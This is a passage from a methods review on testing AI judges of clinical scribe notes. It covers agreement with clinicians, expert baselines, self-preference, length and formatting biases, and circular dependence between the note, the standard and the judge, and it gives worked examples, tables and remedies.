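For each case, two clinicians separately compared three to five of Hyperscribe's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria. An AI model then scored the notes against each rubric three times. The team accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. With the rubrics in use, the best note outscored the worst by a median of about 83 percentage points, but the filter would have produced a sizeable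 gap anyway.

The team also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each case. Each one cost two cents, compared with about $29.50 for a clinician's. The team then used Kendall's tau to compare how the rubrics ranked ten new notes per case. Tau is the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

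| | Hyperscribe versions 1 to 4 | Versions 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score of the notes | 83% to 84% | 94% to 95% |
| Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| Tau, a clinician's rubric and o3's | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because clinicians' rubrics agree less with each other once most notes score close to 100% and there is little difference left to rank. They attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics. That is hard to reconcile with their method, because o3 wrote one rubric per case, 823 in all, and the team apparently used the same ones throughout. It is more likely that the later notes differed in ways that o3's rubrics happened to capture.

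The same AI scorer applied every rubric. If it overlooked a wrong dose, it could do so under both clinicians' rubrics and o3's, and all three rankings would agree. The study shows that a model can write criteria that rank notes about as a clinician's criteria do, but not that clinicians who read all ten notes would have ranked them the same way, since the only human judgments of the notes were choices of best and worst.

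### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also agree with a clinician by accident. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, using chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions. Three models (Llama 3.3, the medically trained OpenBioLLM, and GPT-5 Mini) judged whether each answer was complete, using a three-point scale, a five-point scale with descriptions, or a checklist for each question.

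The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen complete answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

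Adding scored examples to the prompt mostly made the judges flag more answers. With GPT-5 Mini on the three-point scale, F1 for finding incomplete answers in one collection rose from 0.54 to 0.67 but AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so a team that looked only at F1 would have chosen the worse judge.

DeLucia and colleagues then compared the judge's and clinician's reasons in cases where both called an answer incomplete. The judge identified the clinician's concern in 24.6% of these cases, the reasons partly overlapped in 45.2%, and they did not overlap in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that might fall on the abdomen, but the judge marked the answer incomplete for omitting a list of warning signs and of conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make exercise unsafe. A developer who followed the judge's feedback would have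 made the answer longer without adding the warning the clinician wanted.

The 24.6% figure may not be low. The study didn't measure how often two clinicians would give the same reason, and that rate might not be much higher. In the Ghent study, a second clinician confirmed a colleague's report of missing information only about 32% of the time. GPT-5 Mini also decided which reasons matched, although it was one of the judges being tested. The result still supports recording which fact the judge says is missing, because an overall verdict doesn't show whether the judge and the experts gave the same reason.

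One group of results looked much better, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. For those results, clinicians had written the criteria for a good answer, but GPT-4.1 had decided whether each answer met them. When the judges received the same criteria, they were repeating GPT-4.1's task, so the AUC measured how well they agreed with GPT-4.1. DeLucia and colleagues rightly leave these figures out of their conclusions. Evaluators who see agreement this high should check whether a person or a model produced the labels.

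### How far experts agree with one another

An agreement figure between judge and expert means little without knowing how well experts agree with each other on the same notes. A kappa of 0.45 between judge and expert would be poor if two experts reached 0.80. If they reached only 0.47, as two independent clinicians did in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the judge would agree with an expert about as well as another clinician would. Fixed cut-offs, such as calling any kappa above 0.6 "substantial", don't account for how well experts agree with each other.

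The comparison has to be like for like because a consensus of several physicians is steadier than any one of them, so almost any competent rater will agree with the consensus more often than with an individual. Philipp and colleagues therefore held out each physician in turn and compared that physician with the majority view of the other nine.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One physician with another | 0.612 |
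| One physician with the other nine's majority view | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with all ten physicians' majority view | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with all ten physicians' majority view | 0.616 |

Against the proper baseline, Gemini 3 Flash is about level with a physician and GPT-5.4 Mini falls short. If the team had used only the agreement between pairs of physicians as the baseline, Gemini would have seemed better than a physician and GPT-5.4 Mini just as good. These were short answers to exam questions, with a reference answer on the screen, so experts and judges will probably both agree less about clinical notes.

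A second panel of experts can serve the same purpose. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the clinical reasoning scores from a group of AI judges had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the main expert panel's scores, compared with 0.31 for a second human panel. The comparison is weak, though, because the AI judges' figure comes from 300 cases and the second panel's from 30.

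The choice of expert reference can change measured agreement as much as the choice of judge. Li and colleagues describe a study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first figure overstates agreement because each additional expert gives the judge another chance to match one.

Evaluators also cannot replace the experts with more judges. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, four AI judges and the clinicians assessed the same 50 chatbot responses, and all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. When GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human verdicts, it was more lenient in 16 cases and stricter in one. Evaluators who relied on agreement among the four judges would have missed that all of them were too lenient.

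Expert reviewers are the reference standard, but they can be wrong. If clinicians overlook an omission and the judge finds it, measured agreement falls even though the judge is right. Evaluators can check for this by sending disputed notes to an adjudicator who doesn't know whether the judge or the clinicians flagged the problem. The number of disputes decided in the judge's favor is worth publishing, because kappa counts all of them against the judge.

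### One criterion at a time

In the PDSQI-9 ratings, physicians agreed with each other much more on some criteria (0.765 for citations) than on others (0.394 for accuracy). If a judge's agreement with a physician were 0.55 on both, it would be clearly lower than the agreement between physicians on citations, but higher on accuracy. Averaging over the whole form would hide both differences.

A judge's agreement with experts also varies by criterion. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), which tested AI-written intake notes, the correlation between physicians' scores and a judge's ranged from 0.664 to 0.862 on one collection, depending on which of three rating schemes they used.

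The spread was wider in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases. Six physicians scored the reports from 0 to 3 on each criterion, and the team tuned a separate judge prompt for each one. On cases held out from tuning, the judge's average error ranged from 0.33 points, for whether the right specialists were included, to 1.67 points, for the quality of the final conclusion. Giving every conclusion a 1.5 would never produce an error above 1.5 points, so the judge may have done worse on that criterion than a constant score, although the 1.67 figure may include penalties for missing scores. Tuning roughly halved the error on factual accuracy, from 1.22 to 0.63, but did not change the error on conclusions.

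Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. An evaluator can reasonably use a judge for the criteria on which it matches the experts and have people score the rest. For scribes' notes, it is most important to report agreement separately for accuracy and completeness, because judges are much worse at finding omissions than inaccuracies.

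### Testing on notes like those the judge will meet

Agreement also depends on how much the notes differ in quality. Suppose the true quality of a set of notes has a variance of 1.0, and the random error in a single score has a variance of 0.5. The ICC is 1.0 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If the same raters score notes whose quality varies less, with a variance of 0.25, and their error variance stays at 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33.

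This matters for the Wisconsin result because the team deliberately made some of the summaries bad. A commercial scribe's notes will mostly be fluent and fairly good, and a judge that easily spots a terrible summary may not be able to tell such notes apart. Agreement between clinicians' rubrics fell as Hyperscribe improved, which is the same effect. Shah and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the spread of the scores alongside the agreement, so that readers can tell whether low agreement comes from poor judging or from similar notes.

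When a sample mixes several systems and one scribe is much worse than the others, a judge can get a high correlation by giving that scribe's notes low scores, even if it can't rank any one scribe's notes correctly. A judge can also misrank the systems themselves. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with specialists about which model gave the best answers, but disagreed about the order of the rest. Their average tau with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Evaluators who want to use the judge on one product should calculate agreement using only that product's notes.

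The sample also has to be large enough, and many are too small. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of AI-written case reports, sensibly gives both a weighted kappa (0.76) and an absolute-agreement ICC (0.77) for clinical coherence, but both come from only 30 assessments of ten cases. The judge and clinicians agreed in 24 of the 30. Even if those were 30 separate cases, the true agreement rate could be from about 63% to 90%.

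For rare errors, the number of faulty notes matters more than the total. Judge B's detection rate of 50% came from 100 notes, but only ten were faulty, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Evaluators can add notes that experts have found faulty, provided they report detection and false alarms separately, because the extra notes would change the kappa. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) has publicly released ratings of the ACI-Bench notes by both human experts and AI judges, so others can calculate agreement on visit notes without recruiting their own clinicians. The ACI-Bench encounters are staged, though, and a team still needs clinicians to rate some of its own scribe's notes to learn how a judge will perform on them.

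## Testing whether the judge favours its own model's writing

A judge that agrees well with clinicians on average can still be too generous to one model's notes. Researchers call this self-preference when a judge rates its own model's text higher than other judges do. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two scribes, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, and an OpenAI model grades the notes. Self-preference could decide the result. If both scribes used the same OpenAI model, the comparison would be distorted much less because both would gain about equally, although the judge might also overlook more errors in both.

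### Favouritism or a deserved win

Counting how often a judge prefers its own model's text is not enough to show bias, because a model that writes the best notes should win often. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from general questions. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time. A vote of three other models put Qwen's answers ahead 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers, even though comparing the two judges alone would suggest a small bias in its favour.

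Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, use a measure that holds the text fixed. Several models write a text for the same case, and each model then ranks all the texts. For each text:

self-preference = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the text's own judge

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means that the model that wrote the text ranked it higher than the other judges did. Suppose five models each write a note about the woman with the cough, and each then ranks all five notes. The model that wrote note A ranks it second, and the other four rank it third, fourth, third and fourth, an average of 3.5. The result is 3.5 − 2 = +1.5 places. The quality of the note cancels out because all five judges read the same note. A model that writes poor notes can also show self-preference, for example by ranking its own note fourth when every other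 judge ranks it last.

A positive result may reflect the judge's preference for a style of note rather than for its own text as such. A model trained to list every negative finding will write notes that way, and may rank such notes highly whoever wrote them. Either preference would bias a hospital's comparison of two scribes.

### Eight models judging one another

Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a platform for clinical questions. Each model answered every question, then judged all eight answers, unnamed and in random order. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight, without ties, on overall clinical judgement.

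On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges showed this effect. The average places in the table are calculated from the team's published win rates and mean ranks. The self-preference figures are also corrected for the order in which the answers appeared.

| Judge | Average place from outside judges | Average place from own judge | Self-preference | Own-answer win rate | Own score minus outside score |
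|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
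| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

The two OpenAI judges have by far the largest figures, which is a concern because about two thirds of the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used OpenAI's models as judges. The medical subject mattered much less than the judge. The average ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

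Opus's +0.97 is hard to compare with the other figures because the measure could not have detected much more self-preference from Opus. The outside judges already ranked its answers second on average, so even if Opus had ranked them first every time, its figure would have been only about +1.0.

The pooled figure of 1.22 places also slightly overstates how far a judge raises its own answer, because each outside judge raises its own answer too and pushes the other seven down. When eight models all judge one another, this effect accounts for an eighth of the figure, so the judge raises its own answer by about 1.07 places.

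Ansari and colleagues then removed the five criteria on 100 of the questions and asked the judges only to rank the answers by overall quality. Self-preference was +1.26, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. On 200 questions, they labelled every answer with its model's name. Self-preference fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15, so the usual precaution of hiding the names does almost nothing to prevent it.

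Judges also ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol favours GPT-5.6 Terra.

In the second half of the study, each of the eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. The judges ranked the doctors' side of the conversation after two, four, six and eight turns. Self-preference was about half as large as on the questions, between +0.53 and +0.62, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

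### Why win rates and raw scores tell different stories

A judge's win rate for its own answers depends on both the quality of the answers and the judge's bias. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first overall, so most of those wins were deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B won only 18.8% of its comparisons and would look unbiased by that measure, yet it still placed its own answers higher than the other judges did. In the simulated consultations, Qwen 3.5 122B went from the best doctor at two turns to the worst at eight, and its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its self-preference stayed positive, between +0.38 and +0.62.

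A judge's raw scores reflect both its general strictness and any bias towards its own writing, so comparing them with other judges' scores can hide bias or suggest it where there is none. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so it must have scored those even lower. *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, reports "severe bias" in the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B because it scored its own work 0.882 while other models scored that work 0.786, but a judge that is lenient to every model would produce the same gap.

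A test for self-preference should first subtract each judge's general leniency. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) did this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* for twelve judges on HealthBench, a set of medical chats that judges score against yes-or-no criteria. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdicts of five models from different families. After the correction, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Five of the twelve judges scored their own answers slightly too low.

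That is much weaker self-preference than if all eight judges favoured themselves, and the form of the judging probably explains some of the difference. Ansari's judges ranked competing answers side by side. In a separate test of instruction-following, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges compared two texts than when they checked one text at a time. This is a reason to check each note against the transcript rather than ask a judge which of two notes is better.

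### What remains unknown for clinical notes

Ansari and colleagues tested answers to clinical questions, not notes. The writer of an answer can choose the advice, the sources and the amount of detail, but a scribe has to record a particular conversation. This leaves less room for a judge's taste to affect accuracy scores, though completeness and readability scores depend more on preference.

Clear criteria don't remove the problem, though. Pombal and colleagues also used tasks in which a computer program can determine the right verdict, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. For each judge, they took the cases in which a text had failed and calculated:

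ratio = share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passed ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so this ratio compares two kinds of fairly rare mistake, but the few mistakes it made were heavily in its own favour. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

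The Stanford study's physician review is also unfinished. When GPT-5.6 Sol places its own answers at 1.7 and the seven outside judges place them at 4.7, the outside judges could be the ones who are wrong. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, which introduced these questions, gives some reason to doubt that, because the older GPT-5.5 tended to rank models higher when specialists ranked them lower. But GPT-5.5 is a different model, and only the physicians' ratings can show which judges are right. The team also generated each answer once and ran each judgement once, so the results don't show how much self-preference varies from run to run.

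### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that models recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each text. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own texts that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. Recognition and preference go together there, but that doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a text with a distinctive style would be both easier to recognise and closer to what the judge prefers. The naming experiment also counts against a simple version of this theory, since telling the judges which answers were theirs made them slightly less biased.

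Judges may also prefer familiar wording. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear when a judge's own texts are compared only with equally familiar texts by others. Pombal and colleagues still found a ratio of 1.48 on code among the most familiar quarter of texts. On HealthBench the ratio was 1.03, but most of these judges had shown little bias there to begin with.

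The best evidence that style contributes to the bias comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style. They checked that the rewriting changed little of the content. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate for its own answers was 18.7 percentage points higher than the outside vote's before the rewriting and 7.2 points higher afterwards. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.4. More than half of the bias in these cases therefore seems to have come from surface wording, though these are old models, tested before they were trained to be assistants.

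A judge can also repeat its own model's factual mistakes without any favouritism, in which case rewriting the note would change nothing.

### Estimating the bias with human ratings

Rank comparisons need outside judges, who have biases of their own. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings as the standard. The authors, from Amazon Web Services, fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, it is:

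judge's score = judge's general level + slope × human score + own-model bonus + family bonus + error

The general level accounts for how strict or lenient the judge is, and the slope accounts for how widely it spreads its scores compared with people. The own-model bonus applies only to text from the judge's own model, and the family bonus applies only to text from related models. Each bonus is how many points higher the judge scores that text than equally good text from an unrelated model.

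In the paper's illustration, the general level is zero, the slope is 0.8 and the own-model bonus is 0.25. If people rate two texts at 0.5 each, the judge gives the unrelated model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own model's text 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If its own model's text were worse, the judge might give both texts the same score, and the bias could not be detected without the human ratings.

The team applied the method to nine models' responses to 596 prompts, which included general questions and news articles to summarise. Three trained raters scored each response. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses, and the GPT and Claude judges also overrated responses from other models in their families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The overrating was small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the leading models' scores were close enough that it could change their order.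 All nine models are now obsolete, so the method is more useful than the estimates.

The test works only if the human ratings are good. Random error in the ratings hides part of the real difference in quality, which the regression may then count as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their raters' agreement was low by one measure (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28). As a check, they replaced the human ratings with scores from unrelated AI judges and got similar results.

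The regression also assumes that people and the judge have the same preferences about features such as length. If only the judge prefers long texts, and its own model writes long ones, the own-model bonus will include a reward for length. Adding length to the regression hardly changed the estimates in this study, but the result could be different for a scribe's notes.

### Length, position and formatting

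Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length of an answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, and of between 1.66 and 3.00 places in the simulated consultations. Some of this gain may be because longer answers were more complete. Length can't easily explain the self-preference figures, because every judge saw the same answer at the same length. On the questions, models favoured their own longer answers less than their shorter ones, but in the consultations they favoured the longer ones more.

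In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other without being better, so the right verdict was a tie. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer answer than the shorter one. It also shows the result of a similar test in which both answers had the same content, but only one used markdown, the simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points.

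| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | +76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | +72 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | +10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | +68 points |

When Soumik cut the end off one of two answers, all five judges chose the longer, complete one at least 88% of the time. So they could recognise missing content, but three of them also rewarded padding, which is a fault in a scribe's notes. A judge that favours length could reward the wordiness that Suki's reviewers marked down.

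Formatting had an even larger effect. Two people who reviewed 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in at least 73% of those pairs. A scribe that writes bulleted notes could therefore outscore one that puts the same facts in paragraphs. If the judge's own model tends to write in bullets, the result will look like self-preference.

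Studies disagree about whether the order of two texts affects a judge's choice. Soumik showed his judges two identical answers and found almost no preference for the first or second. But Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, gave six judges pairs of real discharge summaries in both orders, and the judges reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. A judge can call identical texts a tie, but position may determine its choice between different texts of similar quality, so evaluators should test for this effect on real notes. Pakull's judges were also all open-weight models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and these may be less consistent than the commercial models.

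### When the competitor is a clinician

A judge may also favour machine-written text in general. *CLI-RAG* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) describes a system that writes a SOAP progress note from the other documents of a hospital visit. The system used LLaMA-3 70B and Mistral-7B to write notes for 1,108 visits in a public collection of hospital records. Mistral-7B then compared generated notes with the clinicians' own, with their sources hidden, and preferred the generated notes in 96% of cases.

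The 96% figure is weak evidence of quality. The judge had written one of the two sets of notes, and neither an outside judge nor a clinician checked its choices. It compared the notes on structure, fluency and completeness, but not on accuracy. LLaMA's notes were also about 20% longer than the clinicians'.

The results aren't clear evidence of self-preference. The results table gives 96% for LLaMA-3 70B and 93.5% for Mistral-7B. If Mistral judged both sets of notes, it scored the other model's slightly higher than its own. That would suggest either a bias towards machine-written notes or that the notes really were more complete, but we can't tell which without outside judges.

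Pakull and colleagues compared AI judges' verdicts with those of four clinicians at University Hospital Essen in Germany. The clinicians judged 35 discharge summaries written by people against a Qwen model's summaries of the same stays. Across five criteria, they preferred the human text 84.6% of the time and the machine text 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The AI judge gpt-oss-120b chose the machine text 33.7% of the time. Some of the difference could be random error, because this judge never called a tie and guessing would produce 50%. But another judge, MedGemma, matched the clinicians in only about 42% of comparisons, averaged over both orders of presentation. Guessing would probably have matched them slightly more often, so MedGemma seems to have favoured the machine text.

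The Qwen model that wrote the summaries was also one of the judges. Pakull and colleagues argue that self-recognition was not the main cause, because other judges switched to the machine text more often than Qwen did when the order changed. Position bias weakens this argument, because a judge that always picks the first text will switch to the machine summary whenever that summary moves into first place, whichever model wrote it.

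People can also favour human writing. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers to global health questions, found that human raters had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating to a human answer. For AI judges rating answers from their own model family, the odds ratio ranged from 0.79 for MedGemma to 1.66 for Gemini. The human answers may have been rated higher partly because they were better, but evaluators should still format all the notes alike for clinicians as well as for AI judges.

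### A test to run on one's own notes

An evaluator can adapt the Stanford method to notes:

1. Collect notes of the same consultations from the judge's own model and from at least two models of other families. If a scribe's vendor won't name its model, generate the notes with known models instead.
2. Remove names and put every note into the same template, with the same headings and the same use of bullets.
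3. Give the transcript and all the notes to the intended judge and to at least two judges from other families. Have each judge rank the notes twice, in different random orders.
4. For each note by the judge's own model, subtract that judge's rank from the average rank the outside judges gave it, then average the results across consultations.
5. Have clinicians rate a random sample of the notes without knowing who wrote them, to find out whether the judge or the outsiders were closer to the truth.

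About 120 consultations should be enough for a first answer. For a similar comparison of scores, Ansari and colleagues calculated that 119 paired observations give a 90% chance of detecting a fairly small effect (0.3 standard deviations).

Many judges only flag errors in notes and don't rank them. A better test for these judges is to plant the same errors, such as a doubled doxycycline dose, in notes by different models and compare how many the judge misses. Suppose it misses 30 of 100 errors in its own model's notes and 20 of 100 in the others. The difference is 10 percentage points, but with so few notes the true difference could be anywhere from about −2 to +22 points. The same miss rates with 300 notes in each group would narrow the range to roughly 3 to 17 points, which is clear evidence of bias. The evaluator should also compare false alarms on sound notes, because a judge can favour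 its own model by flagging the other models' notes too readily.

### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that wrote none of the notes. This prevents the judge from favouring its own model's writing, but it may still favour length, bullets or machine-written text in general.

A panel of judges from several model families is the usual alternative, but the evidence for it is mixed. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges by majority vote. On code, this cut the ratio from about 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's own work and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On simple instructions, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The five judges wrongly passed the same failures more often than chance would predict, which a vote can't correct. Pakull and colleagues' panel of three did not measurably improve agreement with clinicians.

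A model's vote for itself can change the ranking even in a panel of eight judges. In the Stanford study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with a mean rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's vote for itself, Sol's mean rank becomes about 4.7 and Sonnet's about 4.5, which puts Sonnet ahead. Excluding votes from the writer's own model, and preferably from its whole family, requires no further judging once the panel has voted.

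More reasoning doesn't seem to help. On simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio didn't clearly change between low reasoning effort (1.71) and high effort (1.60), and every reasoning level Pombal and colleagues set for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a higher ratio than its default.

Judging each pair in both orders helps reduce position bias. Soumik combined this with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear gain.

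Length is harder to control, because a strict word limit or a penalty for long notes would also penalise a scribe for recording more of the relevant facts. A safer check is to pad some good notes with repeated or empty sentences and see whether their scores rise. If they do, the evaluator can change the judge's instructions or score completeness fact by fact, so that repetition doesn't raise the score.

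Evaluators with enough human ratings can also correct the scores afterwards. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated own-model and family bonuses. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) describes a more general correction, which uses human choices to learn when a judge is too confident, for example when one text is longer or comes from the judge's model family. It reduced such errors on five collections of paired answers and improved the judge's predictions of human choices. Either correction holds only for texts like those people rated, so a new version of the scribe or the judge requires a new sample of human ratings.

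## Finding circular dependence between the note, the standard and the judge

A judge from an unrelated model family can't favour its own writing, but the score can still be circular. This happens when the note depends on the same source as the standard or the judge, because an error in that source affects both and the comparison doesn't reveal it. Suppose the woman with the cough says she is "ten years off the cigarettes", and the scribe takes this to mean ten years of smoking. If the model that prepared the fact sheet made the same mistake, even an impartial judge will mark the note correct.

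Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used one model's answers as the key and marked other models against it, so a judge's preferences could not affect the scores. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models gave it. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks when they were right and the key was wrong.

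### Where the same model can enter twice

The model behind a scribe, or a relative of that model, can affect the score in at least seven places.

| Place | How the dependence arises | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Training notes | The scribe learned from notes by the judge's model | Up, if the judge prefers the inherited style |
| Reference notes | A related model wrote the reference | Up for notes that resemble it, down for notes that improve on it |
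| Rubric | A related model chose the criteria | Up, if the criteria leave out what the scribe tends to miss |
| Fact sheet | A related model listed the facts | Up when both miss a fact, down when only the list misses it |
| Filtering of test cases | Models discard cases that they can't verify | Up, because the hardest cases disappear |
| Grading | The judge shares the scribe's misreadings | Up |
| Expert labels | Clinicians see a model's verdict before giving their own | Up for the judge's agreement with experts; either way for the scribe |

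Fox and colleagues' omission benchmark has two of these links. AI models listed the facts for its test notes and discarded the notes in which they couldn't confirm that a fact was missing. The multi-step method that did well on the benchmark also relies on models to list the facts. If models tend to overlook some kind of fact, it won't be on the fact sheets, no test note will omit it on purpose, and the benchmark can't show that the method would miss it.

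A model that writes the test cases can also skew them. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of artificial hospital records made by NHS England. GPT-4o wrote the notes and most of the patients' histories, and further model calls checked and rewrote them. During development, GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. A judge that checks one note at a time can't catch this, because each note correctly records its own patient's allergy. If the fault had remained, a tool that always wrote "allergic to penicillin" would nearly always have been right. The team now draws allergies at random according to how common they are nationally, but no clinician has reviewed the released notes.

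### Training on the judge's own writing

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 general prompts. The team trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the large models judge these "students" against one another.

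Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. At an average win rate of 50%, that score would mean the student's own judge gave it about 62% and the other judge about 38%.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
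|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Older series from the same company | 2.8% |

Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect. Where the effect occurred, it grew with the share of model-written text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

The judges identified their students' answers no better than chance, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text is no safeguard. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the students had clearly acquired distinctive styles. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

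The percentages come from general questions and 2024 models, so they may not apply to clinical notes. But training data can link a note-writing model to its judge in the same way, because developers often train small note-writing models on larger models' notes. For example, a scribe built on an open-weight model and trained on GPT-4o's notes would look unrelated to an OpenAI judge.

### Shared blind spots

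Suppose a scribe records 1,000 facts and misreads 100 of them, a true error rate of 10%. The judge also misreads 100 of the 1,000. The error rate the judge reports depends on how many facts both misread.

| Facts the judge misreads | Real errors caught | Correct facts flagged | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100, in the same way | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 of those and 50 others | 50 | 50 | 10% |
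| 100 at random | 90 | 90 | 18% |

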